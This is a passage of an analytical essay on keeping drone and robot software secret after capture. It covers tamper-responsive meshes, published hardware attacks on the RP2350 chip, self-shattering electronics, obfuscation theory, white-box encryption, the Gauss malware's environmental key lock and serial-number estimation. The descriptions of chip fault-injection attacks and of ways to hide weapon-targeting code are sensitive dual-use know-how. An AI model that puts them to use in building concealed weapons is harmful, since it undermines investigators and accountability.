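Suppose the drone's electronics fit in a 6 by 5 by 2 centimetre box. A mesh film 0.1 millimetres thick would weigh about 1.5 grams, a one-millimetre layer of resin about 12 grams, and a separate coin cell 3 grams. Together they would add about 5.5% to the drone's mass. The power a rotor drone needs to hover rises roughly with its weight raised to the exponent 1.5, so a 30-minute flight would shrink to a little under 28 minutes.

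That seems acceptable for protecting a valuable secret, though the sealed box also traps heat. A computer that runs a neural network may produce 10 watts or more of heat, which has to escape without an opening that investigators could use. The same coin cell would weigh more than twice as much as a 1.29-gram robot like Hsiao's.

Erasing a key takes very little energy. A capacitor the size of a grain of rice can hold thousands of times the energy needed to overwrite one, so the circuit could finish the erasure even if a crash tore out the main battery. Monitoring the mesh for years takes far more energy. If the monitor and memory draw 10 microwatts, a 3-gram coin cell holding 2,430 joules lasts about 7.7 years. Lasting 20 years would take nearly 8 grams of cells, before allowing for the charge they lose on their own.

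The tamper response must also tolerate rough treatment. Suppose a drone lands 500 times a year and each landing has one chance in 10,000 of triggering an erasure by mistake. These erasures would disable 4.9% of the drones each year, roughly doubling the 5% loss rate in the earlier illustration. Somebody might also find the disabled drones. The mesh that Immler and colleagues use as a key has the same problem, because a crash that bends it could change the key, just as drilling would.

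Making the sensors less sensitive reduces false alarms but raises the chance that the response fails when investigators open the machine. In the earlier illustration, investigators would recover about ten machines in 20 years. If each response fails with probability *f*, the chance that investigators never get a machine with its keys intact is exp(−10*f*). For that chance to be at least 95%, *f* can be no more than about 0.5%, which would be difficult to achieve in a flying machine that has just crashed.

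### What happens when the battery runs out

The owner has to decide whether the decryption key should survive a power failure. If the key is in powered memory, a flat battery erases it. This protects well against someone who finds the dead machine months later, but it also means the machine can't decrypt its own software after a recharge unless somebody supplies the key again.

The owner could send the key by radio, but either the robot would have to request it or the owner would have to know when to send it. The owner would also have to know that the robot hadn't been captured. A request from a robot recharging in the sun could look exactly like one from the same robot on an investigator's bench. Checking its reported position wouldn't help much if investigators could feed the robot false navigation signals. Visiting every robot in person would avoid the radio problem but would be expensive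 and could expose the whole operation.

The alternative is to keep the key in permanent memory or recreate it with a physical unclonable function (PUF). The robot can then restart by itself, even after capture. Once its battery is flat, its sensors stop working, so investigators can open it before they restore the power. A mesh that doubles as the key could still protect the robot without power, because breaking the mesh would destroy the key, provided that ordinary crashes don't destroy it too.

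A compromise would be to keep the key in the machine but require a short code to unlock it and limit wrong guesses. TechRadar's *A 19-year BitLocker PIN crack just became a 20-day job* describes how researchers at the Technische Universität Berlin defeated this protection on some Windows computers. At one guess every ten minutes, trying a million six-digit codes takes about 19 years. The researchers found ways to restore an older copy of the memory that recorded the failed guesses, which reset the limit and cut the worst case to about 20 days. A long random code would prevent such guessing, but the robot's owner would again have to supply a secret from outside at every restart.

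It is easy to decide whether a single-use machine should keep its key after losing power. Kloeppel's robotic flies or a one-way attack drone could receive a key before launch and lose it when the battery died. The choice is much harder for Flynn's cable-mender, which would stay in place for decades, or an insect-sized spy that runs out of power whenever the light is poor. Such a machine becomes useless if it erases its key with every power failure, but if it keeps the key, the secret depends on how well the chip withstands attack.

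### The RP2350 challenge

The British computer maker Raspberry Pi tested the security of its RP2350 chip by offering money to anyone who could extract a secret from it. The RP2350, released in August 2024, is a small processor that costs about a dollar. It has secure boot, permanent switches for disabling the debugging connections, and detectors that stop the chip when they sense a voltage disturbance. The company put the 128-bit secret in memory that can be written only once, but admitted that "everything is hackable given enough time and resources".

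Raspberry Pi offered $10,000 for the first successful attack on the chip within a month. According to the company's *Security through transparency*, nobody claimed the prize, so it doubled the amount and extended the deadline to the end of 2024. It then received four valid entries and paid each winner the full $20,000. Hextree, a security firm that Raspberry Pi had hired to test the chip, found another attack. All five attacks required physical access.

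| Attacker | Method | Result | Fixed in the later A4 revision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Cut power to the secret memory at a precise moment | Restored debugging | Yes |
| Marius Muench | Dropped the supply voltage during a reboot | Ran unsigned code | Yes |
| Kévin Courdesses | Fired a laser pulse at the back of the chip | Bypassed the signature check | Yes |
| IOActive | Imaged the memory cells with an ion beam | Read pairs of bits in combination | No |
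| Hextree | Used two electromagnetic pulses | Left protected memory readable | Yes |

Cullen's attack exploited one of the chip's safety checks. When the chip starts, it reads its security settings from the secret memory, and between those readings it reads a known value to detect power faults. Cullen cut the memory's power just after the chip had read the known value. The memory then kept returning that value in place of the settings. This made the chip switch off its main processor cores, start its alternative ones and allow debugging, after which Cullen could read the secret.

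IOActive imaged the chip's memory cells without running the chip. The images showed whether a pair of neighbouring cells contained at least one 1, but not which cell contained it. In a random 128-bit secret, about 16 of the 64 pairs should be 00, which can be read directly from the images. Each of the other 48 could be 01, 10 or 11, leaving 3^48, or about 8 × 10^22, possibilities, far fewer than the original 3 × 10^38 but still a great many to try. Raspberry Pi suggests storing each secret bit as either 01 or 10, because the two look the same in the images.

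*Security through Transparency* (Muench, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) later described the attacks together and proposed defences. By then Raspberry Pi had replaced the original chip with a revision called A4. According to the company's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, A4 fixes every attack in the table except IOActive's. The revision came out almost a year after the original chip, when the company had already sold more than half a million boards of the RP2350 family. Like the Jetson update, the new chip doesn't protect a robot that is already in a laboratory.

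A newer attack may defeat the revision. In September 2026, Hackaday's *Laser Your Way Into Debug Mode On The RP2350* reported that Ledger Donjon, the security team of a company that makes cryptocurrency wallets, had read the 128-bit secret. The team shone an infrared laser through the back of the chip to change the setting that kept debugging off. The article doesn't specify whether the chip was an original or an A4.

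Raspberry Pi's encryption software has held up better. A second $20,000 challenge, launched in July 2025, is to recover a key by measuring the chip's power use or emissions. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2* (2026), nobody had succeeded after almost six months, so the company switched off some protections and extended the deadline to 31 October 2026. The company's own testers could distinguish a key of all zeros from one of all ones, so some information leaks, but they could not recover a normal key. The lack of a winner is only modest evidence of security, since a government could spend far more than $20,000 on breaking into an important robot.

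Other protected chips may not fail as quickly, since the RP2350 is cheap and the contestants could buy as many as they wanted to practise on. But specialised security chips can also be broken. Tropic Square, which makes one called TROPIC01, gave samples to Ledger Donjon for an audit that began in December 2025. By late January the team had a successful laser attack, which can make the chip run an attacker's software. Tropic Square says the attack affects every production version in use.

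The RP2350's voltage detectors stop the chip but don't erase the secret, so an attacker can restart it and try again. Erasing the secret after a few detections would have made attacks that needed many attempts much harder. But a robot's motors can also disturb the voltage, especially when a propeller hits something, so collisions could erase the secret by mistake.

### Electronics that shatter

Erasing a key leaves the hardware intact. In January 2013 the US military research agency DARPA announced a programme aimed at destroying the hardware as well, called Vanishing Programmable Resources (VAPR). DARPA's *This Web Feature Will Disappear in 5 Seconds* (2013) explains that armies leave electronics scattered over battlefields, where an enemy might study them. The agency wanted devices that worked as well as ordinary ones until a trigger made them break down. Defense One's *DARPA aims to turn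 computer chips into dust* (2014) lists the possible triggers as a radio command, the passing of a set time or a change in the surroundings.

Fortune (2015) reported that DARPA set aside about $18 million for the programme. IBM received $3.5 million to work on using strained glass to shatter chips. PARC, a Xerox research laboratory, received about $2.1 million for a similar idea. According to a contract notice in SAM Daily (2014), PARC would build glass bases with "dummy" circuits, so the initial aim was to prove the method rather than destroy a working robot's computer.

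PARC demonstrated the method several dozen times at a DARPA event in September 2015. PARC's *DARPA-Funded Vanishing Electronics Offers Commercial Promise in Personal Data Protection* describes how visitors pointed an ordinary laser pointer at the device. The light triggered a small heater, which started a crack in the stressed glass, and the device broke apart within a couple of seconds. PARC says the method can leave particles too small to see.

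Researchers later tried to destroy ordinary silicon chips. Pandey and Mastrangelo (2022), in *Towards Transient Electronics through Heat Triggered Shattering of Off-the-Shelf Electronic Chips*, cut grooves into the backs of chips and packed the grooves with tiny plastic spheres containing a liquid. At about 160–190 °C, the liquid turned to gas and the spheres swelled to more than 100 times their original volume, forcing the grooves open. The chips shattered in 0.35 to 12 seconds. The grooves could have split a chip into about 400 pieces. Pandey and Mastrangelo counted 20 pieces as a success, and their best result was about 240.

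Heating a silicon chip one centimetre square and half a millimetre thick from room temperature to 175 °C takes about 13 joules, ignoring losses. A one-gram lithium cell stores around 40 times as much, so even a small robot could supply this energy while its battery had charge. Factory soldering often exceeds 190 °C, though, so the owner would have to fill the grooves afterwards or keep them cool. The grooves might also make the chip more likely to break in a hard landing. Pandey and Mastrangelo did not study power supply, packaging or the reliability of a working chip, so their method is far from a usable defence for a robot.

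Many other experimental devices dissolve instead of shattering. *Stretchable and Biodegradable Thermally Expandable Composites with Microfluidics* notes that these devices generally need to react with water, which makes it hard to destroy one chosen component. No public evidence shows that an army has fielded a robot whose chips disintegrate on command.

### What investigators can still find

Shattering a chip doesn't necessarily destroy a key stored in permanent memory. If a chip one centimetre square breaks into 240 equal pieces, each is about 0.65 millimetres across. A 256-bit key stored at one square micrometre per bit would occupy less than a thousandth of one piece. Finding the right piece and imaging its cells would be very hard, but IOActive's attack shows that reading individual memory areas without running the chip is possible. The owner would do better to erase the key before shattering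 the chip.

Even perfect erasure leaves the frame, motors, battery, camera and circuit board, and investigators learned a good deal about the V2U from parts like these. Encrypted files that keep their original sizes may show whether the machine carried a neural network of a few megabytes or several gigabytes. An unusual protective mesh might help identify the manufacturer, and it suggests the owner thought something inside was worth hiding. Tamper response can protect the software well but do little to hide what the machine looks like, how far it could fly or what it could sense.

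### Anti-tamper as delay

In 2015, the US Defense Department issued Directive 5200.47E, a policy on protecting weapons from reverse engineering. It makes anti-tamper protection part of designing systems that contain critical technology. The department describes this protection as engineering meant to prevent or delay an opponent's use of that technology, making it harder to copy or alter the system or develop countermeasures.

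Delay is the more realistic aim. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in a 2004 report that anti-tamper techniques should make reverse engineering so slow, difficult and expensive that the United States will have replaced the technology by the time anyone succeeds. It also found that weapons programmes struggled to apply the anti-tamper policy, partly because protection added cost and was harder to include late in a design.

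This reasoning applies best to an owner who keeps changing the machines. Ukrainian researchers already find it hard to develop a countermeasure before Russia modifies its drones again, so even a short extra delay could make an investigation too late to be useful. Delay helps much less when a robot has to stay in the same conduit for 20 years, because the owner can't replace the technology without replacing the robot.

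## Running a program without revealing it

Anti-tamper hardware guards a secret inside the machine, so the protection ends when somebody extracts it. More ambitiously, some cryptographers have asked whether mathematics alone can keep a captor from understanding the software, even if the captor has a complete copy and can run it at will.

Programmers have long scrambled code by removing names, adding junk instructions and tangling the order of the steps. This slows an analyst down, but nobody can say by how much, so an owner who needs 20 years of secrecy would rather have a proof of security.

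### The ideal, and a program that defeats it

*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, revised from a 2001 paper) defines an ideal obfuscator. It turns a program P into a program O(P) that computes the same function. O(P) should also be a "virtual black box", so that anything someone can efficiently work out from its code, they could also have worked out efficiently by only feeding inputs to P and reading the outputs.

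Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can do this for every program. They constructed a program that nobody can hide, which works roughly like this:

1. Pick two secret random numbers, α and β, each 128 bits long.
2. Let program C output β if its input is α, and 0 for any other input.
3. Let program D take another program as its input, run it on α, and output 1 if the result is β and 0 if it isn't.

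An investigator who can only feed inputs to C will see only zeros, because trying every possible α at a billion a second would take about 10^22 years. D doesn't help either, because the investigator would have to write a program that turns α into β without knowing either number. From the outside, C therefore looks the same as a program that always outputs 0.

An investigator who has C's code can feed it to D. Even scrambled, C still turns α into β, because an obfuscator must not change what a program does. D therefore outputs 1, whereas the dummy would have produced a 0. The investigator has learned something from the code that no feasible amount of watching could have shown. C and D can also be combined into one program, with an extra input bit to choose between them, and the investigator then feeds the program its own code.

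In the full version, the investigator recovers the program's entire source code in time roughly proportional to the square of the program's running time. The result holds even if the obfuscator has unlimited computing power, and it extends to obfuscators that occasionally change the program's output.

This is less of a problem for a robot's owner than it sounds, because flight software doesn't normally accept other programs as input and test them for a secret number. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and one of them, Amit Sahai, says in *Better Security Through Obfuscation* in Communications of the ACM that other researchers overinterpreted the theorem. The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, but one might still hide how a particular drone picks its targets. The owner would need a separate proof for that drone's program, and nobody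 seems to have published one for anything similar.

### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The same 2001 paper proposed a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, usually shortened to iO. Take two programs P₀ and P₁ that have the same size and always give the same outputs, such as one that calculates x(y + z) and one, padded if necessary, that calculates xy + xz. An obfuscator meets the goal if nobody can tell which of the two it started from. More exactly, for every efficient test A, the difference

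|Pr[A(O(P₀)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(P₁)) = 1]|

must be negligibly small.

Goldwasser and Rothblum showed that an efficient obfuscator of this kind is also the best possible one, as *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) notes in a short review of the field. Suppose Q does the same job as P, has the same size, and reveals as little as any such program can. Nobody can tell an obfuscated P from an obfuscated Q. An obfuscated Q can't reveal more than Q itself, because anyone who holds Q could run the obfuscator on it. So the obfuscated P reveals no more than Q does.

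The owner still doesn't know how much iO will hide. It will conceal the drone's list of targets if some version of the drone's program does, but not otherwise. For most programs, nobody knows whether such a version exists.

For over a decade nobody knew how to build such an obfuscator either. Researchers proposed a plausible construction in 2013, but others soon broke many of its successors. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first construction whose security follows from the hardness of problems that cryptographers had already studied for years. It is secure if four such problems are hard. One is decoding messages scrambled with a random linear code, which communication engineers have failed to solve for decades. Another involves elliptic curves, which already protect much of the internet's traffic.

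Relying on elliptic curves is a weakness if the owner wants the program to stay secret for 20 years, because a large quantum computer could solve the elliptic-curve problems that protect it. Investigators could copy the obfuscated program now and wait for such a computer. Constructions based on lattices, a different branch of mathematics, are meant to resist quantum computers, but they tend to depend on newer assumptions, and researchers have already found attacks on some versions of those assumptions.

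### What it costs at present

The usual way to build iO starts from functional encryption, in which a special key lets its holder learn the result of one calculation on encrypted data and nothing else about the data. The owner encrypts the program together with an empty input. The person running it then adds the input one bit at a time, and each decryption produces a new encryption that includes the next bit. Every step therefore runs the encryption procedure inside the decryption procedure, which is extremely slow.

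Sahai told Communications of the ACM that the 2020 construction's overhead was too high to be worth estimating. In an early family of constructions, the size of the obfuscated program grew with roughly the eleventh power of the original's size, which researchers later reduced to the fifth power. Even at the fifth power, making the original program ten times larger makes the obfuscated version 100,000 times larger.

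In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced the repeated encryption with matrix multiplications. They estimate that this makes the step at least 2^118 (about 3 × 10^35) times faster, and that it now takes less than 10^−31 % of the total running time. The remaining work, decryption, is as slow as before. If both figures are close to their limits, the old step took about 330 times as long as everything else, so the whole calculation would be only a few hundred times faster. In their June 2026 revision, they still describe iO as "far from practical".

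Measured obfuscation times are rare. According to Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO*, notes on a podcast interview with the group building Diamond iO, obfuscating a four-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If "four-bit" refers to the input, as it seems to, anyone could learn the circuit's complete behaviour by running it on all 16 possible inputs, so there would be nothing left to hide. By comparison, a black-and-white image of 64 by 64 pixels has 4,096 bits.

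According to Suegami (2025), in *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, the prototype hid only a fixed key rather than the whole circuit, and its security settings might have been too optimistic. The group, which the Ethereum Foundation supports because it wants private transactions on its blockchain, planned to obfuscate programs with at least 64 input bits in the third quarter of 2026. PSE's plan, *Machina iO*, lists this work as 10% complete. *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) describes the missing pieces as "technically concrete", provided that its assumptions hold.

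Progress could be fast. Boaz Barak, who co-wrote the impossibility paper, points out that other cryptographic methods were extremely inefficient at first and later improved by about 20 orders of magnitude. But an owner deploying robots today can't use an improvement that arrives in 2040, and investigators will still have today's code.

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data, is already much faster, but it isn't a substitute because its results are also encrypted. A robot would have to carry the key to decrypt a command such as "turn left" before acting on it.

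### Programs that run only once

However well a program is scrambled, investigators who can copy it can run it again from the beginning as often as they like. In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed *one-time programs*, which work on a single input and are useless afterwards. Software alone can't achieve this, so they assumed a simple piece of trusted hardware called a one-time memory. It holds two values, releases whichever one the user asks for, and erases the other.

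The rest of the program is a *garbled circuit*. For each wire, the owner picks two random keys, one for 0 and one for 1, and then encrypts each gate's table of results with the keys of the wires that lead into it. Someone who has one key for each input wire can decrypt exactly one line of each table, which gives the key for the next wire, and so on until the output. The one-time memories release only one key per input bit, so the user can choose an input but can never try a second one.

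This would suit a machine that only ever makes one small decision, but it is unworkable for one that navigates by camera. EfficientNet-B0, the image network from the extraction experiments, needs about 390 million multiplications per picture. If each multiplication takes 100 gates and each gate takes up 32 bytes, the robot needs a new garbled circuit of about 1.2 terabytes for every picture, or 37 terabytes a second at 30 pictures a second.

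Investigators who captured a robot would also have its one-time memories. If they can read both values from each memory, they can run the program on any input and work out what every gate does. Given the attacks on the RP2350, cheap memories of this kind would probably fail eventually. An intact robot would also contain unused programs, each of which investigators could run once.

Trusted hardware also reduces the overhead of iO. In *HardCODE*, Saha, Sinha and colleagues (2025) assume a tamper-proof module that stores a secret key, and they obfuscate a standard test circuit with very little overhead. They believe this is the first practical demonstration of iO. But the circuit has only six gates and five inputs, so running it on all 32 possible input combinations reveals everything it does. For a captured robot, the hard part is making a module that nobody can open, and an owner who had one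 would already have most of what they wanted.

### White-box encryption

*White-box encryption* tries to hide only a key, in software that runs on a computer the attacker fully controls. Companies use it in payment apps and video players, and a robot's owner might use it to protect a storage key on a chip with no secure memory. The designer turns the encryption procedure into a set of large lookup tables with the key already mixed in, then disguises the numbers that pass from each table to the next.

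Published white-box designs have a poor security record. Stanley Chow and colleagues presented the first white-box version of AES in 2002. Two years later, Billet, Gilbert and Ech-Chatbi showed how to extract its key in about 2^30 steps, which takes about a second at a billion steps a second. Other researchers published designs in 2006, 2009 and 2010, and attacks broke them in 2010, 2012 and 2013.

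Those designers had published their methods, which helped the attackers. Entrants in a 2017 contest called WhibOx could keep theirs secret. They submitted 94 programs with hidden AES keys, and other people broke all of them. The program that lasted longest took 28 days to break. Three of the 27 programs in the 2019 contest were unbroken when it closed, but Goubin, Rivain and Wang published attacks on all three the following year.

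Many of these attacks use the same correlation method as BarraCUDA, but apply it to the values the program writes to memory. This is easier than measuring a chip, because those values contain no noise except what the designer adds on purpose.

Investigators may not need the key, because if a robot's software can decrypt its storage, they can copy the decryption tables to another computer and use them unchanged. Judging by these contests, white-box encryption might delay them for weeks, but relying on it for years would be reckless.

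### Locking a program to a condition in the world

All of these methods leave the captor with everything needed to run the program. In *Environmental Key Generation towards Clueless Agents*, Riordan and Schneier (1998) proposed that the machine carry an encrypted program without the key, and calculate the key from something in its surroundings. Until the machine senses the right thing, neither it nor its captor can decrypt the program.

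Suppose *x* is the condition, such as a place or a name. The owner stores two random numbers, *s₁* and *s₂*, and a check value *v* = H(*s₁*, *x*), where H is a hash function, which is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. Whenever the machine senses something new, *y*, it calculates H(*s₁*, *y*). If the result is *v*, it uses H(*s₂*, *y*) as the key. Investigators can read *s₁*, *s₂* and *v*, but the only practical way to find *x* from these is to guess it.

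Cryptographers can prove a stronger version secure. *Lockable Obfuscation* (Goyal, Koppula and Waters, 2017) describes a way to hide a program that releases a message only when a calculation on its input gives a secret "lock value". The proof assumes only that one well-studied lattice problem is hard to solve. The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because it covers only this kind of program and requires a lock value that nobody can guess.

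#### The Gauss payload

The best real test is Gauss, spy software that Kaspersky announced in 2012. Investigators quickly understood most of it. *On Gauss* (2012), a post on the cryptographer's blog Cryptography Engineering, describes it as fairly ordinary government malware that seemed to collect mainly banking data. It also carried an encrypted part that nobody could open.

Securelist's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, by Kaspersky's researchers, explains the lock. On each infected computer, Gauss

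1. lists the folders in which Windows looks for programs, and adds any installed program whose folder name starts with a character that comes after "z" in the computer's character table, such as "~" or an Arabic or Hebrew letter,
2. forms every possible pair of names from the list,
3. combines each pair with a stored random number and hashes the result about 10,000 times,
4. compares the answer with a stored value, and stops if no pair matches,
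5. otherwise combines the matching pair with a second random number and hashes again to get the decryption key.

Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of known names without success, then published samples and asked the public for help. Its article reports no solution, and nobody seems to have published one since, although an intelligence service could have decrypted the payload without disclosing it. If nobody has decrypted it, the payload has resisted attack for 14 years even though anyone could get a copy, which is far better than any white-box design has done.

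At a billion hashes a second, a computer can still make 100,000 guesses a second with 10,000 repetitions per guess, so it can try ten million in under two minutes. The investigators' difficulty is knowing which guesses to try. The code that selects folder names gives them a clue by showing what kind of character the right name starts with.

Quarkslab's *a brief history of armored malware and malicious crypto* compares Gauss with Bradley, an earlier and more elaborate design with three encrypted layers. Decrypting one layer of Bradley produces the key to the next, whereas Gauss appears to decrypt all its parts at the same time.

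#### How many conditions are enough

The strength of the lock depends on how many conditions the investigators have to try. Hashing a predictable reading does not strengthen it, because the resulting key is just as predictable, as *Moonshine* (2021) explains for keys drawn from a device's surroundings.

| Condition | Possibilities | Time to try all at a billion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| One square metre of a city of 500 square kilometres | 5 × 10^8 | Half a second |
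| One person, if the investigators had everyone's data | 8 × 10^9 | 8 seconds |
| Any of 2^40 equally likely conditions | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| One square metre anywhere on Earth | 5.1 × 10^14 | 6 days |
| One square metre of the city, in one particular minute of 20 years | 5.3 × 10^15 | 2 months |
| Any of 2^80 equally likely conditions | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 million years |

Repeating the hash 10,000 times, as Gauss does, would increase the time from 18 minutes to about 127 days. A thousand computers would cut that to about three hours.

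Most conditions a robot might plausibly look for are near the top of the table. Investigators also know where they found the machine, which narrows down its possible destinations. Kloeppel's hunter-killer fly could store a hash of each leader's DNA signature instead of the signature, and a passerby who found the fly would learn nothing from the hash. But a security service that suspected its own president was the target could check his DNA against the hash in a moment.

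Sensor readings are also noisy, and a hash needs exactly the right input. In *Secure communication based on ambient audio*, Schürmann and Sigg (2013) got matching keys from the sounds around two devices only by adding error correction, which lets slightly different recordings count as the same. A lock that tolerates more variation leaves an attacker fewer distinct conditions to guess. A folder name is much easier to use as a key because a computer reads it the same way every time.

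#### What a robot can't lock

A robot could reasonably lock a rare action, such as what it does on reaching one particular room, but it can't lock the software that keeps it upright, avoids branches, saves power and finds somewhere to land, because it needs that software nearly everywhere. If a condition comes up in ordinary use, investigators can also reproduce it on a bench.

Target recognition is hard to keep locked because the robot has to examine every picture before it knows whether the target is there, so the network that does this must already be unlocked. The network would also have to turn every view of the target, from any angle and in any light, into the same long, unguessable number. A label such as "lorry" would be reliable but easy to guess, while a detailed description of the picture would differ each time. Lockable obfuscation could in theory hide the network as well, but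 running a whole image network inside it would be far beyond a small robot's computer.

The lock also protects the program only until the condition occurs. If investigators capture a robot just after it unlocks its program, they may find the decrypted version in its memory.

### Keeping the program somewhere else

The owner could keep the program on a distant computer. The robot would send its sensor data to that computer, which would run the program and send back commands. A captured robot would contain no copy of the program to extract, and no future breakthrough in chip attacks or mathematics would change this. Running the program remotely is the only method here that protects the code indefinitely, as long as nobody breaks into the owner's computer.

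Sending commands to the robot by radio produces a signal that others can detect, and the robot comes to depend on it. A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 2 metres during a delay of a tenth of a second. If the commands go through a satellite in geostationary orbit, the round trip takes almost half a second and the drone covers nearly 10 metres, so it needs its own software for avoiding branches.

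When the connection fails, the robot has to act by itself, and investigators can read the program that controls what it does. The RQ-170 was programmed to fly home, and Iran's engineer claimed to have exploited this. A more secretive owner might program the robot to land and switch off. That would reveal almost nothing, but anyone with a jammer could then collect intact robots.

If a captured robot's connection still works, investigators can also test the distant program by showing things to the robot's camera and observing the response. The distant computer can stop responding, but only if the owner realises that somebody has captured the robot. Detecting the capture is as hard here as it is when a robot requests its key by radio.

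An owner would probably divide the program. They would keep the flight code on board, where a finder would learn little that isn't already in ArduPilot, and keep the code that chooses targets at their own base. That works for a drone over a city with good reception, but not for one that flies without a radio, like the Molniyas over Zaporizhzhia.

### Running the machine and watching it

Even a perfect virtual black box lets people feed it inputs and read its outputs, so investigators with a working robot can still test how it behaves. If mathematics alone protects the software, they can test it without the robot by copying the obfuscated program onto a thousand ordinary computers and running all the copies at once.

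When a robot's behaviour is simple, observing it reveals as much as reading its code. The flight formula from the firmware analysis has four unknown constants, so an observer can find them all by taking four well-chosen measurements and solving the resulting simultaneous equations. No obfuscator can prevent this, because the constants follow from what the machine does.

Random tests can miss rare behaviour, including when investigators use them to imitate a neural network. If only one of 2^80 equally likely conditions triggers a behaviour, random tests will practically never find it. The owner can therefore hope to hide what the robot does in circumstances that nobody would think to test, but not its everyday behaviour. For example, investigators will discover that a drone is built to attack propane tanks as soon as they show it a picture of one.

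## What one captured machine reveals about the others

Investigators who test a captured drone on a bench can learn what the owner's other drones do only if the drones are alike enough. Premise 5 of the argument against permanent concealment depends on this similarity, which is safer to assume for some parts of a machine than for others.

| Part of the machine | Same in the other machines? |
|---|---|
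| Frame, motors and sensors | Nearly always, because factories make them in batches |
| Chips and other bought parts | Mostly, until the owner changes supplier |
| Neural network weights | Usually, because training is expensive and copying is free |
| Software version | Only if the owner can update machines already in the field |
| Keys | Only if the owner was careless |
| Task, maps and recordings | Often not |

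Giving each machine its own key takes little effort, but it protects only what differs between machines, such as their recordings. If 1,000 machines carry the same program under 1,000 different keys, investigators need only one key to read the program. The owner gains more by giving each machine only its own task. If each of Kloeppel's hunter-killer flies carried one leader's DNA signature instead of several, a captured fly would expose only one name, though the owner would need more flies.

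In practice, knowledge of one captured machine's hardware carries over well to others. FlightGlobal reports that Conflict Armament Research, a group that traces weapons found in war zones, identified drones in Ukraine as Iranian by comparing their parts with those of drones it had documented in the Middle East between 2017 and 2022. In July 2023 the group examined the remains of two Geran-2s, compared them with earlier specimens and recognised a new variant made in Russia.

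Parts also persist from year to year. *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones* (Daly, 2026) compares a Geran-2 that killed two people in Ivano-Frankivsk in March 2026 with one from an attack in February 2025. Both contained the same family of microcontroller and the same USB interface chip, although Chinese parts had replaced some simpler components. According to DroneXL (2026), German transistors appear in every Geran variant, and Ukrainian military intelligence has catalogued 5,534 foreign components from 190 Russian weapons. Someone who opens an unfamiliar Russian drone can therefore look up many of its parts.

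But a single captured machine may not be typical. A Geran drone that came down in November 2023 had a mobile-network modem taped to its tail fin, and another in September 2024 reportedly carried a Starlink satellite terminal. CSIS describes both as apparent experiments. By June 2025 almost all Gerans had a tidier version of the modem, while the Starlink terminal never became standard, an outcome nobody could have predicted from the two wrecks.

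While breaking German ciphers, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rule for estimating the chance that the next specimen will be of a type nobody has seen before. That chance is roughly the share of specimens so far whose type has turned up only once. If investigators have ten specimens and two are the only ones of their type, the chance is about 20%. With only one specimen, the rule always gives 100%, but this isn't a useful estimate because a single specimen contains no information about how varied the population is. Investigators would have to rely on indirect clues, such as whether its parts look mass-produced.

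### Estimating numbers from serial numbers

During the Second World War, the Allies estimated German tank production from serial numbers on captured equipment. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023) explains that gearbox numbers were especially useful because they ran in an unbroken sequence, while chassis numbers came in blocks with gaps between them.

Suppose an owner numbers machines 1, 2, 3 and so on, and investigators recover *k* of them at random. If the highest serial is *m*, the owner has made at least *m* machines and probably a few more. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) estimates how many more from the gaps. The *m* − *k* numbers that investigators haven't seen below *m* fall into *k* gaps, so the average gap is (*m* − *k*)/*k*. Adding one average gap above the highest serial gives

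N ≈ m + (m − k)/k = m(1 + 1/k) − 1.

With five specimens and a highest serial number of 60, the 55 unseen numbers below 60 form five gaps that average 11. Adding one average gap to 60 gives an estimate of 71 machines. If the owner had made 108 or more, the chance of all five serials being 60 or lower would be less than 5%, so the plausible range is 60 to 107. A single specimen with serial number 60 would give an estimate of 119, with a range of 60 to about 1,200.

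The method worked well in wartime. For June 1940, it gave an estimate of 169 tanks a month. The conventional intelligence estimate was 1,000, and German records later showed that the true figure was 122. For August 1942, the method gave 327, compared with an intelligence estimate of 1,550 and a true figure of 342.

Analysts still use serial numbers this way, and the letter in a Geran-2's number also identifies the factory. Long War Journal's *Drone Fragment Offers Clue About Russia's Shahed-136 Production Rate* (2023) discusses a Geran-2 fin marked "Ы421", which appeared in a video that October. Somebody had photographed one marked "Ы002" in early July, so Russia had probably made at least 420 of that series in about four months. *Ukraine Shoots Down Russia's 30,000th Shahed Drone, Slowing Alabuga's Production Pace* (Khomenko, 2025) reports that the numbers had passed 11,900 by December 2024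 and reached 30,000 in July 2025.

More detailed serial numbers can reveal more. Each Russian Kh-101 cruise missile has a 13-digit serial that seems to include the quarter and year of manufacture, the batch and the missile's place in the batch. Long War Journal's *Estimating Russia’s Kh-101 Production Capacity* (2022) used the serials of 16 downed missiles to calculate that Russia had built at least 402 since spring 2018. The calculation assumes that every batch had at least 20 missiles, because one missile was the 20th in its batch.

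The estimate needs more care for a hidden population. *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) extends the formula to numbering that doesn't start at 1, but it still assumes a random sample. Older machines have had more time to fail, so investigators would find too many low serial numbers and underestimate the total. The formula also estimates how many machines the owner has ever made, including those already lost. An owner who keeps 1,000 machines in operation by replacing the 5% lost each year will have made 2,000 after 20 years.

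An owner can easily defeat the method by choosing serial numbers at random from a very large range, because the highest one then reflects the range rather than the number of machines.

The machine's parts may still help analysts estimate how many others were made. In 1944 Allied analysts examined the 64 road wheels of two tanks and worked out how many moulds the German factories were using. British wheel makers told them how many wheels those moulds could produce, and from this the analysts estimated that 270 tanks were made in February. The true number was 276. Moulded rotors or casings on a robot might allow a similar calculation.

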